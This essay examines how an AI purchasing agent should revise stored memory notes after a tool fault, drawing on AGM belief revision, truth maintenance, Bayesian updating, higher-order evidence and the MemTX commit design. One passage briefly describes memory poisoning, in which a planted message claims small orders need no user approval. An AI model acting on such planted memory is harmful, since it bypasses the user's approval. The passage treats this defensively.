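Withdrawal requires a nearly complete record of what each conclusion rested on, and people have nothing like that. Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France but can't say where they learned it, and it would be odd to tell them to stop believing it. Such cases motivate the *coherence* view of belief, which holds that an agent may keep a belief, wherever it came from, as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs. On this view, the purchasing agent should keep relying on Tuesday's notes until it learns something that conflicts with them.

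### Harman's argument from limited memory

The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a version of this view in *Change in View* (1986). *Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram 1991) quotes the main passage. Harman says that people can remember and retrieve only so much, so they should save room for important things. Someone who kept the reasons for every belief would have to store an enormous number of premises, mostly things they once saw or heard, along with many intermediate steps. Nobody does this, so a theory that demands a remembered reason for each belief would require people to give up most of their beliefs.

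Harman's alternative is a form of *epistemic conservatism*, the view that believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it. The person then needs a special reason to stop. Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book that positively believing one's reasons were no good would be such a reason.

This makes Harman's rule stricter than waiting for a contradiction. If note (a) says that the stock tool showed Arden as out of stock, the agent can connect Thursday's report to the note and should give up the belief. If the note says only "Arden is out of stock", the agent has no view about its reasons for the belief and may keep it. So under Harman's rule, an agent with poor records will keep more false beliefs than an agent with good records.

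Harman also says that people should not give up a belief they could rationally reinstate immediately. This counts against the delete-and-rederive procedure. The agent could immediately infer (e), that Arden is ending its reagent line, again from Arden's notice, so on Harman's view it should keep (e) throughout.

Feldman objects that Harman overlooks another way to justify old beliefs. Feldman can't remember how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he has a current reason to believe it, because he knows that his beliefs about prominent politicians are generally right and that nobody has recently corrected him on this one. But he thinks that a belief that it will be sunny for Sunday's picnic would be unjustified if he had neither a forecast nor a track record to go on, even if nothing undermined it.

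An agent could likewise trust an unsourced note because its notes usually turn out to be right. This reason is weaker for notes from a day when a tool was broken, so Feldman's approach would make the agent more doubtful about Tuesday's unsourced notes. Unfortunately, the agent would also become more doubtful about (c) and (d), the notes about Birch's delivery time and the user's wish, if it couldn't tell that they had nothing to do with the tool.

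Millgram objects that the limit on memory is a fact about people. A computer can easily keep track of the reasons for its beliefs, as Doyle's truth maintenance system did. Judging coherence may be much harder, because it depends on how all the beliefs support one another. Millgram suggests that this would mean calculating the support one belief gives another through every path that connects them, which is a very hard problem even for computers. Harman never defined coherence exactly, so Millgram's suggestion is partly a guess.

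The argument from limited storage is therefore weak for software. But an agent that never wrote down its reasons for a belief can't look them up later, however much storage it has, so it still needs a policy for notes that don't include reasons.

### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

Harman also drew on psychology experiments. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with a total of 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and received false feedback that they had done well or badly. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the results at random beforehand. In the second experiment, observers watched and overheard both the feedback and the debriefing.

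The debriefing was like the report about the stock tool because it removed the reason for believing the feedback without showing how well anyone had really done. Participants and observers still largely kept their first impressions of the participants' ability. A fuller "process" debriefing, which also discussed how such impressions persist, generally removed the participants' false impressions of themselves.

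According to Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Harman concluded from false-feedback experiments that people don't keep track of which beliefs justify which others, and so can't tell when new evidence has undermined a belief. Another possible explanation comes from the biases Ross and colleagues discuss in how people explain success and failure. Someone who hears that she did well may think of reasons why she would be good at the task, and still have those reasons after the feedback is withdrawn. In that case she keeps the belief because she has added new reasons, which she might never have accepted without the false feedback, and not because she has lost track of the original one.

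The impressions that survived were unfounded. The experiments are evidence about what people do, but they give little reason to build an agent that does the same.

### The AGM theory

Logicians have more exact accounts of how to change beliefs while losing as little as possible. The best known is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes.

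The theory represents what an agent believes as a *belief set*, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. No real agent has worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the agent is committed to believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change a belief set:

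- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing. Formally, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the remaining ones no longer imply p.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes other sentences if it has to, so that the result is consistent.

The *Levi identity* defines revision in terms of contraction and expansion: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". The agent first gives up any belief that p is false and then adds p.

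Contraction usually leaves a choice about which beliefs to give up. Suppose the agent believes that Arden is out of stock, and also that Arden's website marks any item that is out of stock. It then finds no mark on the website. The agent must give up at least one of the two beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which. The AGM method considers the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

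Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, which is how useful each belief is for inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the lowest-ranked first. General laws usually rank above single facts because they explain more. Here the agent would keep its general belief about the website and drop (a), which is the desired result after Tuesday.

The same preference could lead an agent to keep a false belief. Suppose consolidation has turned a series of bad readings into the rule "Arden never restocks before Friday". The agent also has a correct note that Arden had no stock on Monday, and on Wednesday it sees that Arden has some. If it ranks the general rule above the single fact, it will keep the rule and throw out the note. Almeida and Casals point out that the theory gives limited guidance on where these rankings should come from.

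### A fault report that contradicts nothing

Two of the AGM postulates for belief revision matter especially for corrupted input. *Success*, p ∈ K * p, requires the agent to accept every new input. *Vacuity* requires that if ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p, so when the input doesn't conflict with the agent's beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing.

The success postulate, which requires an agent to accept new information, would already cause an error on Tuesday if Arden had emailed that morning to say it had plenty of stock. The tool's later reading would contradict the email, so the agent would have to accept the reading and give up the true belief it got from the email.

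On Thursday the agent learns f, "the stock tool returned wrong data on Tuesday". If it had no opinion about whether the tool was working, ¬f is not in K, so vacuity gives K * f = K + f. The agent must therefore keep all of (a) to (e) when it adds the report.

If the agent did believe that the tool was working, it has to give up that belief. But it can still keep (a), which the report doesn't contradict. The postulates also allow it to give up much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an operation can satisfy them by throwing away all the old beliefs whenever an input contradicts one of them. After the same report, one agent could give up only its belief that the tool worked while another also gave up Birch's delivery time and the user's request, and both would have followed the postulates.

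The agent can always choose to contract by (a), but the theory has no rule that an undercutting report should lead it to do so. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies argue that no theory can work if it considers only an agent's beliefs and the logical relations between them. They argue that a theory must also consider the arguments behind the beliefs and allow that new information can defeat those arguments.

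### When a discarded belief comes back

The most disputed AGM postulate for contraction is *recovery*, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. Under recovery, an agent that gives up p and later accepts it again must regain everything it believed before. The postulate is meant to stop contraction from removing more beliefs than necessary.

The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to recovery involving a corrupted source. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend points out that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child at all. Later, the reader learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only source for either.

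This happens because K contains all its logical consequences. Let c be "Cleopatra had a child" and s be "Cleopatra had a son". While the reader believes s, K also contains "if c, then s", because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its second part is. The conditional remains after the contraction because every largest subset of K that doesn't imply c contains it. Suppose such a subset, B, lacked the conditional. Adding it would make B imply c, since B is already as large as possible. B would then already imply "if (if c, then s), then c", which in classical logic is equivalent to c, and this contradicts the choice of B. So when the reader accepts c again, s follows from c and the conditional.

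The purchasing agent could run into the same problem. Suppose the broken tool had shown on Tuesday that Arden was out of both gloves and solvent. After the fault report, the agent stops believing that Arden is out of either. On Friday, Arden writes that one of the two is out of stock, without saying which. Recovery would then bring back the belief that both are out.

Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, a form of contraction that avoids recovery. However, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them by this method also removes the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* would be unable to give up at least one of these beliefs without losing the other. According to the encyclopedia, finding a plausible contraction for belief sets that avoids recovery is still an open problem.

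### Separating basic beliefs from derived ones

One solution is to stop treating every logical consequence as a separate belief. A *belief base* lists only the sentences that the agent holds independently. The agent's other beliefs follow from these sentences, and the agent drops them when the base no longer supports them. If the reader's base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", giving up the belief that she had a child removes both. If the reader later regains the belief that she had a child, the other two do not return with it.

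Two agents can hold the same beliefs on different bases and respond differently to the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

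A folder of notes is much like a belief base, so an agent that writes down a conclusion without its condition turns a derived belief into a basic one. The purchasing agent is in Abe's position because it did this when it wrote "Order from Birch from now on" as a separate note. If it had written "Order from Birch while Arden is out of stock", the preference for Birch would have lapsed once the agent removed (a).

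A belief base still doesn't tell the agent when to remove (a), since the fault report doesn't contradict (a) there either.

### Refusing the input

Sven Ove Hansson and other logicians have also developed *non-prioritised* revision, which drops the success postulate and lets an agent reject new information. In *semi-revision*, the agent accepts an input only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. In *credibility-limited revision*, the agent accepts only sentences from a set it considers credible, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. Makinson's *screened revision* protects a set of core beliefs by rejecting anything inconsistent with them.

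Screened revision looks useful against memory poisoning. An agent with the core belief that every order needs the user's approval can reject a planted message saying that small orders don't. With *selective revision*, it could also accept part of a message, such as a new delivery time, and ignore the rest.

None of this would have stopped the agent from accepting Tuesday's reading. The agent had no reason to distrust the tool, and the reading contradicted nothing it knew. The ability to refuse inputs could even make things worse on Thursday, because an agent with a core belief that its tools are reliable would reject the fault report and keep the bad readings.

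### Gärdenfors and Doyle on whether to store reasons

In 1990 Gärdenfors compared the coherence approach with systems that record reasons, using Doyle's truth maintenance system as the main example. He argued that the burden of tracking the sources of beliefs far outweighs the benefit. People rarely have to withdraw a justification, he wrote, so the great majority of beliefs will stay justified anyway.

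He also thought that an entrenchment ranking could serve much of the same purpose as recorded reasons. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat when it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If the agent gives up the belief about rain, whether it keeps the belief about the hat depends on whether it ranks "if Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining" above or below "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat". If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, the first will rank higher and the agent will give up both beliefs. A suitable ranking could link (b) to (a) in the same way.

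Doyle replied in 1992 that Gärdenfors had not compared how much computation the two approaches need. When reasons depend only on the presence of other beliefs, the time needed to update them is at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and usually much less. When reasons can also depend on the absence of a belief, the worst case is exponential. But revision with a fixed entrenchment ranking can take exponential time too, and the ranking presumably has to change whenever the agent makes a new inference if it is to capture the agent's reasons. Doyle also finds it more natural to record a new inference as a reason than to work out how it changes the whole ranking.

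A ranking also handles multiple reasons for the same belief badly. Gärdenfors discussed a definition on which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second. The purchasing agent could give up either of its two sources for (e) and still believe (e), so neither source counts as a reason under this definition. Gärdenfors knew that the definition had problems and hoped for a better one.

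Doyle also showed how a system that records reasons can imitate Harman's conservatism. The system gives each belief a default reason that holds as long as nobody has directly challenged the belief. An agent could use this default for old notes with no known source, and require specific reasons for the notes it writes from now on.

*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved the two approaches mathematically equivalent, so the choice between them is partly a practical one about what to store. An agent that has kept neither its reasons nor a suitable ranking can't recover the missing information from the proof.

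Gärdenfors's point about frequency may also apply less well to agents than to people. An agent might read hundreds of tool results a day, and one fault can undermine many of them at once.

### How Mem0 and Graphiti resolve conflicts

Some deployed memory systems follow a simple version of the coherence policy. Mem0, one of the systems Zhao and colleagues tested, uses a language model to extract facts from a conversation. In the design its developers published in 2025, the system looks up similar memories for each new fact. The model then adds the fact, uses it to update an existing memory, deletes a memory the fact contradicts, or changes nothing.

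Zep, another of the tested systems, uses a memory engine called Graphiti, which stores facts as links between people, places and other things. Each fact can have dates for when it became true and when it stopped being true. When a model finds that a new fact contradicts an older one, Graphiti keeps the older fact but marks it as invalid from the date the new one took effect.

These rules suit ordinary changes, such as a customer moving house. But when Thursday's report arrives, either system will probably just add it and leave (a) to (e) in place, unless (a) mentions the tool and the model connects it to the report.

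Suppose the repaired tool shows on Friday that Arden has stock. Mem0 can then delete (a) or replace it. Graphiti can mark it as invalid from Friday, but this leaves a record that Arden was out of stock from Tuesday until Friday, which the agent has no reason to believe. Logicians distinguish *updating*, when the world has changed, from *revision*, when the agent has learned more about how things already were. Graphiti's rule treats the Friday reading as a change in the world. To correct the history, someone would have to record that Arden already had stock on Tuesday.

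Nothing contradicts (b) in a way that would make either system remove it, because the agent can keep ordering from Birch whether or not Arden has stock. This may help explain why, in tests by Zhao and colleagues, so many derived records stayed readable in Mem0 and Zep after their source was deleted.

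## The case for lowering confidence instead of deleting

Doyle's system labels (a), "Arden is out of stock", as either in or out, and an AGM belief set either contains it or doesn't. Neither can easily represent the effect of a report that the stock tool *may* have been broken on Tuesday, which leaves the agent with less reason to rely on the reading, but still some. Bayesian theories instead give each claim a probability. Under their standard rule, *conditionalization*, when an agent learns E and nothing else, its new probability for a claim is the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that E was true.

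The agent can apply this rule after a fault only if it stored the tool's reading separately from the conclusion, as in Doyle's system. If it also keeps an estimate of the tool's reliability, it can work out how confident to be in (a) whenever it needs to.

### What a reading is worth

Suppose Arden rarely runs out, so that before Tuesday's reading the agent gives (a) a probability of 0.10. It thinks the tool works with probability 0.99. A working tool shows "out" with probability 0.98 when Arden really is out of stock and 0.02 when it isn't. A broken tool shows "out" half the time, whatever Arden has. After the tool shows "out", the agent reasons as follows:

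1. If Arden is out of stock, the probability of this reading is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9752.
2. If Arden has stock, the probability is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0248.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of (a) is now (0.10 × 0.9752) / (0.10 × 0.9752 + 0.90 × 0.0248), or about 0.81.

On Thursday, an incident report puts the chance that the tool was broken at one half. The agent replaces both 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.5 and repeats the calculation. The reading now has a probability of 0.74 if Arden was out and 0.26 if it wasn't, which lowers (a) to about 0.24. If the agent were certain the tool was broken, both probabilities would be 0.5, the reading would make no difference, and (a) would return to 0.10.

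Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* derives the last result for any instrument that gives one of two answers and does no better than chance. Someone who was 0.8 confident that a wall was red before looking at it should return to 0.8 if she learns that her colour vision is no better than chance. If she started at 0.4, she should return to 0.4.

In using the figure of one half, the agent might count the reading twice. Arden is seldom out of stock, so an "out" reading is already some evidence that the tool is faulty. The calculation above assumes that the engineers estimated the chance of a fault without looking at the reading. If they had already taken it into account, the agent should average the two cases directly. Given the reading, the probability of (a) is 0.84 if the tool was working and 0.10 if it was broken, so the average is about 0.47.

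That difference could change what the agent does. Suppose Birch charges 20 euros more for an order, while an order that Arden can't fill costs the laboratory 50 euros in delays. Birch is then cheaper whenever the probability of (a) is above 20/50, or 0.4.

| What the agent believes about the tool | Probability of (a) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| It worked with probability 0.99 | 0.81 | Birch |
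| Even chance of a fault, already allowing for the reading | 0.47 | Birch |
| Even chance of a fault, before weighing the reading | 0.24 | Arden |
| It was certainly broken | 0.10 | Arden |
| It was swapping its two answers | 0.002 | Arden |

In the last row, the agent ends up more confident that Arden has stock than it was on Monday. It can use the same stored reading whether the defeater is undercutting or rebutting. It also no longer needs (b), the standing rule to order from Birch, because it can use the current probability to choose a supplier for each order.

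Probabilities also show a loss of confidence that the earlier systems do not record. Note (e), that Arden is ending its reagent line, is based on the tool reading and a notice from Arden. Suppose the notice alone would give (e) a probability of 0.84, and the tool reading raises it to 0.995. When the agent learns that the tool was broken, de Kleer's system would still treat (e) as believed, with one fewer supporting set of assumptions. The Bayesian agent lowers the probability to 0.84, which may be high enough to order a spare bottle but not to cancel a yearly contract.

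The weakness of this approach is that if an agent guesses its starting probabilities, the result is also a guess. Some of these probabilities affect the result less than others. If a broken tool always showed "out", the figure of 0.24 would fall only to 0.18. But if the agent had started at 0.50 instead of 0.10, the same incident report would leave it at 0.74.

### Why the number alone is not enough

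Now suppose the agent had kept only "Arden is out of stock (0.81)". On Thursday it learns that the tool was certainly broken. If it started at 0.10 and relied on the tool, it should return to 0.10. If it started at 0.50 and relied on a less informative reading from the tool, it should return to 0.50. If it got the 0.81 from Arden's emails without using the tool, it should keep 0.81. Any rule that uses only "0.81" and "the tool was broken" has to give the same answer in all three cases, so it will be wrong in at least two.

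The agent could fix this by storing the reading's *likelihood ratio*, which is how much the reading changed its odds. The reading was about 39 times as likely if Arden was out as if Arden was not (0.9752 / 0.0248). The agent began with odds of 1 to 9 that Arden was out. Multiplying by 39 gives odds of about 4.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.81, and dividing by 39 later returns the probability to 0.10.

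Even this goes wrong when one fault affects several readings. If the tool showed "out" in two separate queries on Tuesday, multiplying by 39 twice would take (a) to 0.994. But a tool that was broken for the first query was probably broken for the second. If a fault lasts all day, the correct figure is 0.973 when a broken tool answers each query at random, and 0.95 when it keeps repeating its first answer. The agent therefore has to know which readings came from the same tool on the same day, so lowering confidence needs much the same provenance as withdrawal.

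### Weisberg's problem

In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raised a similar problem for a rule that many Bayesians use for evidence they can't put into words. Conditionalization requires some sentence E that the agent becomes certain of. Richard Jeffrey wanted a rule for experiences such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight, which might make someone 0.7 confident that the cloth is green without making her certain of anything. In *Jeffrey conditionalization*, the experience sets a new probability for a claim A directly, and the probability of every other claim X changes to match:

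P′(X) = P(X | A) × P′(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P′(¬A)

Here P is the old probability, P′ is the new one, and P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. The rule changes the probability of A but not the probability of X given A or given ¬A, a property called *rigidity*.

Let A be "Arden is out of stock" and F be "the stock tool is broken". Before the reading, the two claims are independent, so F has a probability of 0.01 whether or not Arden is out. Suppose Tuesday's session then raises the probability of A directly from 0.10 to 0.81. By rigidity, the probability of F is still 0.01 given either A or ¬A, so the claims are still independent. When the agent learns F on Thursday, the probability of A therefore stays at 0.81, although it should fall to 0.10. Miller makes the general point that updating on one of two claims can't create a negative correlation between them if there was none before.

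An agent that conditionalizes on the reading avoids this. The reading depends on both Arden's stock and the state of the tool, so learning it links two previously unrelated claims. The probability of A is 0.81 given the reading alone, but 0.10 given both the reading and the fault.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is for Jeffrey's rule. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of alternatives, where rigidity plainly fails, and that the rule allows later defeaters when applied to a suitable set. In the purchasing case, one suitable set has four members, covering each combination of whether Arden is out and whether the tool is broken. After the reading, the probability of "out and broken" is 0.0042 and that of "in stock and broken" is 0.0376. If the agent then learns that the tool was broken,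 only these two remain, and the first makes up a tenth of their total, so A correctly returns to 0.10. But each further thing that might go wrong doubles the number of combinations.

Miller replies that conditionalization is only one part of the Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part can create the missing link. Gallow instead accepts Weisberg's diagnosis in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, which argues that neither form of conditionalization covers evidence whose meaning depends on the agent's other beliefs, and proposes a new rule that does.

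A software agent can usually avoid this dispute because its tool results are text it can store word for word. It runs into Weisberg's problem when it consolidates its memory and keeps a conclusion with its new confidence but discards the tool result behind it.

### When the agent's own reasoning was at fault

All of this assumes that the agent reasoned well about what the tool showed it. Suppose instead that the tool worked but the agent's reasoning may not have. On Tuesday the agent compared two long price lists and wrote "Birch is cheaper for this month's order". On Thursday the developer reports that the model version running on Tuesday got such comparisons wrong half the time. Nobody doubts the price lists, which are still in storage and settle whether Birch is cheaper. Has the agent lost any of its evidence that it is?

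Philosophers call the developer's report *higher-order evidence*, evidence about how well someone has reasoned or can reason. Their usual example is hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs judgement while the person still feels clear-headed. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. Elga thinks she should become much less confident, even if she was unaffected and her calculation was flawless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version in which the instruments of the pilot, Aisha, strongly support one answer or the other, and pilots at her altitude get this kind of calculation right only half the time.

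Christensen (2010) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence* that evidence of impaired judgment works differently from evidence of a broken instrument. In his example, a scientist is waiting on Sunday for the result of an experiment. If she gets result E on Monday, it will be excellent evidence for her hypothesis. She considers two things that could go wrong at breakfast on Monday. A power surge could throw off her instrument, or someone could drug her coffee and ruin her ability to judge explanations.

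On Sunday she can see that E would not make the hypothesis likely if there were a power surge, but would if she were drugged, since the drug doesn't affect what a good instrument shows about the world. Yet if she learns on Monday that she got E and was drugged, she shouldn't trust her own view that E supports the hypothesis. The confidence she should have on Monday therefore matches Sunday's advice in the surge case but not in the drug case.

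Christensen concludes that Aisha has to *bracket* her original reasons (set them aside at least in part), although they may be as good as ever. Otherwise she could argue that the instruments show she has enough fuel, that she concluded exactly this, and that hypoxia therefore can't have affected her. A pilot whose calculation was badly wrong could make the same argument just as confidently.

Only a reasoner who may be impaired needs to bracket the evidence. Someone on the ground with the same instrument readings as Aisha can use them in full, even while knowing that she may be hypoxic. Similarly, another model can compare the purchasing agent's price lists again. If the developer has since replaced the faulty version, the agent can repeat the comparison itself, and needs to discount the old conclusion only until it has done so. Aisha's position is harder because she has to decide while she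 may still be impaired. An agent still running the faulty version would be in the same position, and whether it could notice anything wrong is a separate, factual question.

Christensen's *Formulating Independence* uses an example to show how much confidence an agent should lose. Alicia works out a conclusion about people's birthdays and becomes 0.99 confident of it. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes people's confident conclusions about such puzzles wrong 30% of the time. She should treat herself as a measuring device that is right 70% of the time and lower her confidence to about 0.7. Her estimate of her own reliability must not depend on the reasoning that led to her conclusion, so she can't raise that estimate by observing that the conclusion follows from what she was told.

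She can still use facts *about* her reasoning. If the drug didn't affect puzzles about people whose names begin with K or L, and every name in her puzzle began with one of those letters, she could raise her estimate again. Likewise, if the developer says that the fault affected only price lists with more than 200 lines, the agent can take into account that its lists had 40 lines.

### Two ways of refusing the doubt

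Some philosophers deny that Aisha should become less confident about her fuel. Suppose the readings and the distances together entail that she has enough. They still entail it after she checks her altitude, because adding information never destroys an entailment. If people ought to believe what their evidence entails, she ought to keep believing that she has enough.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that adding an exception to this rule for people who may be impaired only moves the problem. Aisha could also have reason to doubt whether she was applying the exception correctly, so the exception would need its own exception. At some point there has to be a rule that such doubts can't defeat, and it might as well be the original one.

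On the *steadfast* view, Aisha should dismiss the news about hypoxia and believe that she has enough fuel and that her evidence shows it. On the *level-splitting* view, which Lasonen-Aarnio and Timothy Williamson defend, she should believe that she has enough fuel but also that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Each belief then follows the evidence that bears directly on it.

Level-splitting at least takes the warning into account, but it lets Aisha build a false record of success. Sophie Horowitz points out that if Aisha did this on flight after flight, she could count each conclusion as correct, since she believes them all, and infer from her perfect record that she was never impaired. The purchasing agent would have a more immediate problem. After the developer's report, it would note that its comparison was no better than a coin toss, but it would presumably keep ordering from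 Birch because it would still believe Birch is cheaper.

Both views have a point about accuracy, though. Suppose each pilot's error is the square of the gap between her confidence and the truth. If every pilot in Aisha's position stays 0.99 confident in her own answer, the half who are right have an error of 0.0001 and the half who are wrong have an error of 0.98, for an average of 0.49. If they all drop to 0.5, everyone has an error of 0.25. Lowering their confidence about halves the average error, but it increases the error of every pilot who calculated correctly.

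The dispute therefore depends partly on whom the advice is for. A perfect reasoner will become less accurate by heeding false alarms about its reasoning. In earlier work, Schoenfield distinguished the procedure that is best to follow from the one that is best to plan to follow. Someone designing an agent is choosing a plan and has to allow for the agent sometimes carrying it out badly. That favours lowering confidence, even though the agent will sometimes give up conclusions that were right and well supported.

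### Treating one's own reasoning as an instrument

Applying the stock tool calculation to the agent's own reasoning leads to a contradiction, according to Schoenfield, if the agent takes that reasoning to measure what its evidence supports. In this approach, which Schoenfield calls instrumentalism, the agent would store "my comparison came out in favour of Birch", record how often such comparisons are right, and conditionalize.

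Let L be "there is enough fuel" and E the instrument readings. Before calculating, the pilot is 0.5 confident that E supports L and 0.5 confident that it supports the opposite. After she works it out, her judgement that E supports L acts like a tool's reading and raises her confidence that E does support L. Then she learns about the hypoxia, which makes her judgement worthless as a reading, and she returns to 0.5. Her confidence in L falls too, because people should believe a claim to the degree they expect their evidence to support it. So far, this matches the case of the broken tool exactly.

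But after she has read the instruments and before she has judged what they show, she is evenly divided about which answer E supports, so by the same principle she should be 0.5 confident in L. On this account, then, E makes it rational to believe L only when combined with her judgement. If she understands this, she should be nearly certain that E alone supports neither answer. She can't then also be 0.5 confident that it supports L, and she can hardly go on to judge that it does.

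Schoenfield suggests keeping the instrument but changing what it measures. If the pilot had to answer within five seconds, she would have no idea whether the readings mean she has enough fuel. Given time to think, she would reach a firm view. Starting from her quick opinion, she can defer to her considered view as she would to an expert's, and stop deferring when she learns that she is short of oxygen. By calculating, she then learns what she concludes on reflection, which doesn't raise the same difficulty. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what people do when they give up such beliefs, and doesn't claim that an ideally rational agent would respond this way.

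For an agent's notes, the more modest version may be enough. The note "Tuesday's model version concluded that Birch was cheaper" records the output of a process, and the developer can measure how often that process is right without deciding what rationality requires.

The agent also has an advantage over someone who doubts an opinion she currently holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses the principle that, supposing a person's current confidence in a claim is x, her confidence in it should be x. A doctor who realises that she hasn't slept for 36 hours seems to violate this principle if she thinks her own confidence in a diagnosis is too high. Yet anyone who has consistent probabilities and knows exactly what they are must satisfy it. The confidence recorded in a stored note belongs to an earlier session, so the agent can consider it too high without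 violating the principle.

### Faults the agent can see coming

The corresponding principle for the future is called *Reflection*, and Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984. If Cr₀ is an agent's confidence now and Cr₁ its confidence at some later time, it requires that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

On the supposition that it will later be 0.7 confident in something, the agent should be 0.7 confident in it now. This is sensible for someone who expects to learn more and think clearly. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that there is a 50% chance of rain, although by his own procedures any data that could arrive overnight would bring the forecast below 20% by morning. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast. Van Fraassen uses the case to support a more general principle, that a person's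 current opinion must lie within the range of opinions he thinks he may come to hold.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses Christensen's (1991) counterexample to Reflection. A drug called LSQ makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone is certain that she will take it, she knows what she will believe afterwards, so Reflection requires her to be 0.99 confident now that she will be able to fly. Van Fraassen's general principle requires the same, since 0.99 is the only future opinion she considers possible. But taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly. *Superconditioning* (2024) reports wide agreement that Reflection doesn't hold in general.

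Briggs keeps Reflection for agents who are certain that they will update by conditionalization and that the evidence they update on will be true. For these agents, Reflection follows from the laws of probability, given a few idealising assumptions. A person who expects to take LSQ fails the first condition if she thinks the drug will spoil her reasoning, and the second if she thinks it will give her false evidence.

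Few agents can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the average amount by which the agent expects its later confidence to exceed what its later evidence will support. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, subtracting D cancels the drug's whole effect and leaves the person as doubtful about flying as she is now.

The discount can also be small. Briggs adapts an example from Patrick Maher in which a magician, Persi, will report the result of a coin toss so persuasively that the listener will become certain of it. She is now 90% sure that Persi will know the result, and she thinks he will guess if he doesn't. By her estimate, he therefore has a 95% chance of being right, so D is 0.05. Supposing that she will become certain of heads, she should now be 0.95 confident in it.

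Suppose the purchasing agent learns on Monday that there is an even chance maintenance will break the stock tool the next day. It knows that Tuesday's session will start with a fresh context and won't remember this, so if the tool shows "out", that session will reach a confidence of 0.81. Given Monday's information, the confidence should be 0.24. D is therefore about 0.57, and the agent should subtract that from its confidence in the conclusion if it later finds the conclusion in its notes. It would be better to leave the warning where Tuesday's session will read it. If that session takes the warning into account, it will reach 0.24 without needing a later correction.

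## The case for holding conclusions back until they are confirmed

A warning helps Tuesday's session only if someone suspects on Monday that the tool will break. In the original example nobody did, and by Thursday the agent had placed an order that it could not cancel by changing its notes. If the agent had held back its new conclusions until something confirmed them, it might not have placed the order.

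Databases offer a model for holding conclusions back. A program can write a change provisionally, and other programs normally can't see it until the first one *commits* it. If something fails before then, the database discards the change before any other program has relied on it. Most agent memories have no such stage, so a later session can act on a note as soon as it exists. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemTX* that "a memory write is not a belief commit". An agent can record what a tool showed before believing it, and may need stronger grounds to spend money on a belief than to hold it.

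Waiting also gives evidence time to arrive. An agent often writes a note when it knows least about whether the source was sound. Over the next day or two, a parcel arrives, a supplier replies or an engineer reads a log. If the note turns out to be wrong and the agent hasn't used it in the meantime, there are no conclusions drawn from it to trace.

### From writing to committing

MemTX is a layer of software between an agent and its memory. Each record gives a value for some attribute of some thing, such as Arden's stock of gloves. It also lists the source and its authority, the writer's confidence, the period for which the value holds, who may read it, and which other records it came from. At any time the record is in one of eight states:

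| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Raw | The starting state |
| Tentative | The agent has drafted the record but not committed it |
| Validated | The stage between tentative and committed |
| Committed | The record has passed the checks and other agents can rely on it |
| Action-safe | The record has also passed them in a transaction meant to affect the outside world |
| Quarantined | The record failed a check or lost its source, and MemTX may check it again |
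| Superseded | A newer value has replaced it |
| Revoked | MemTX has withdrawn it permanently |

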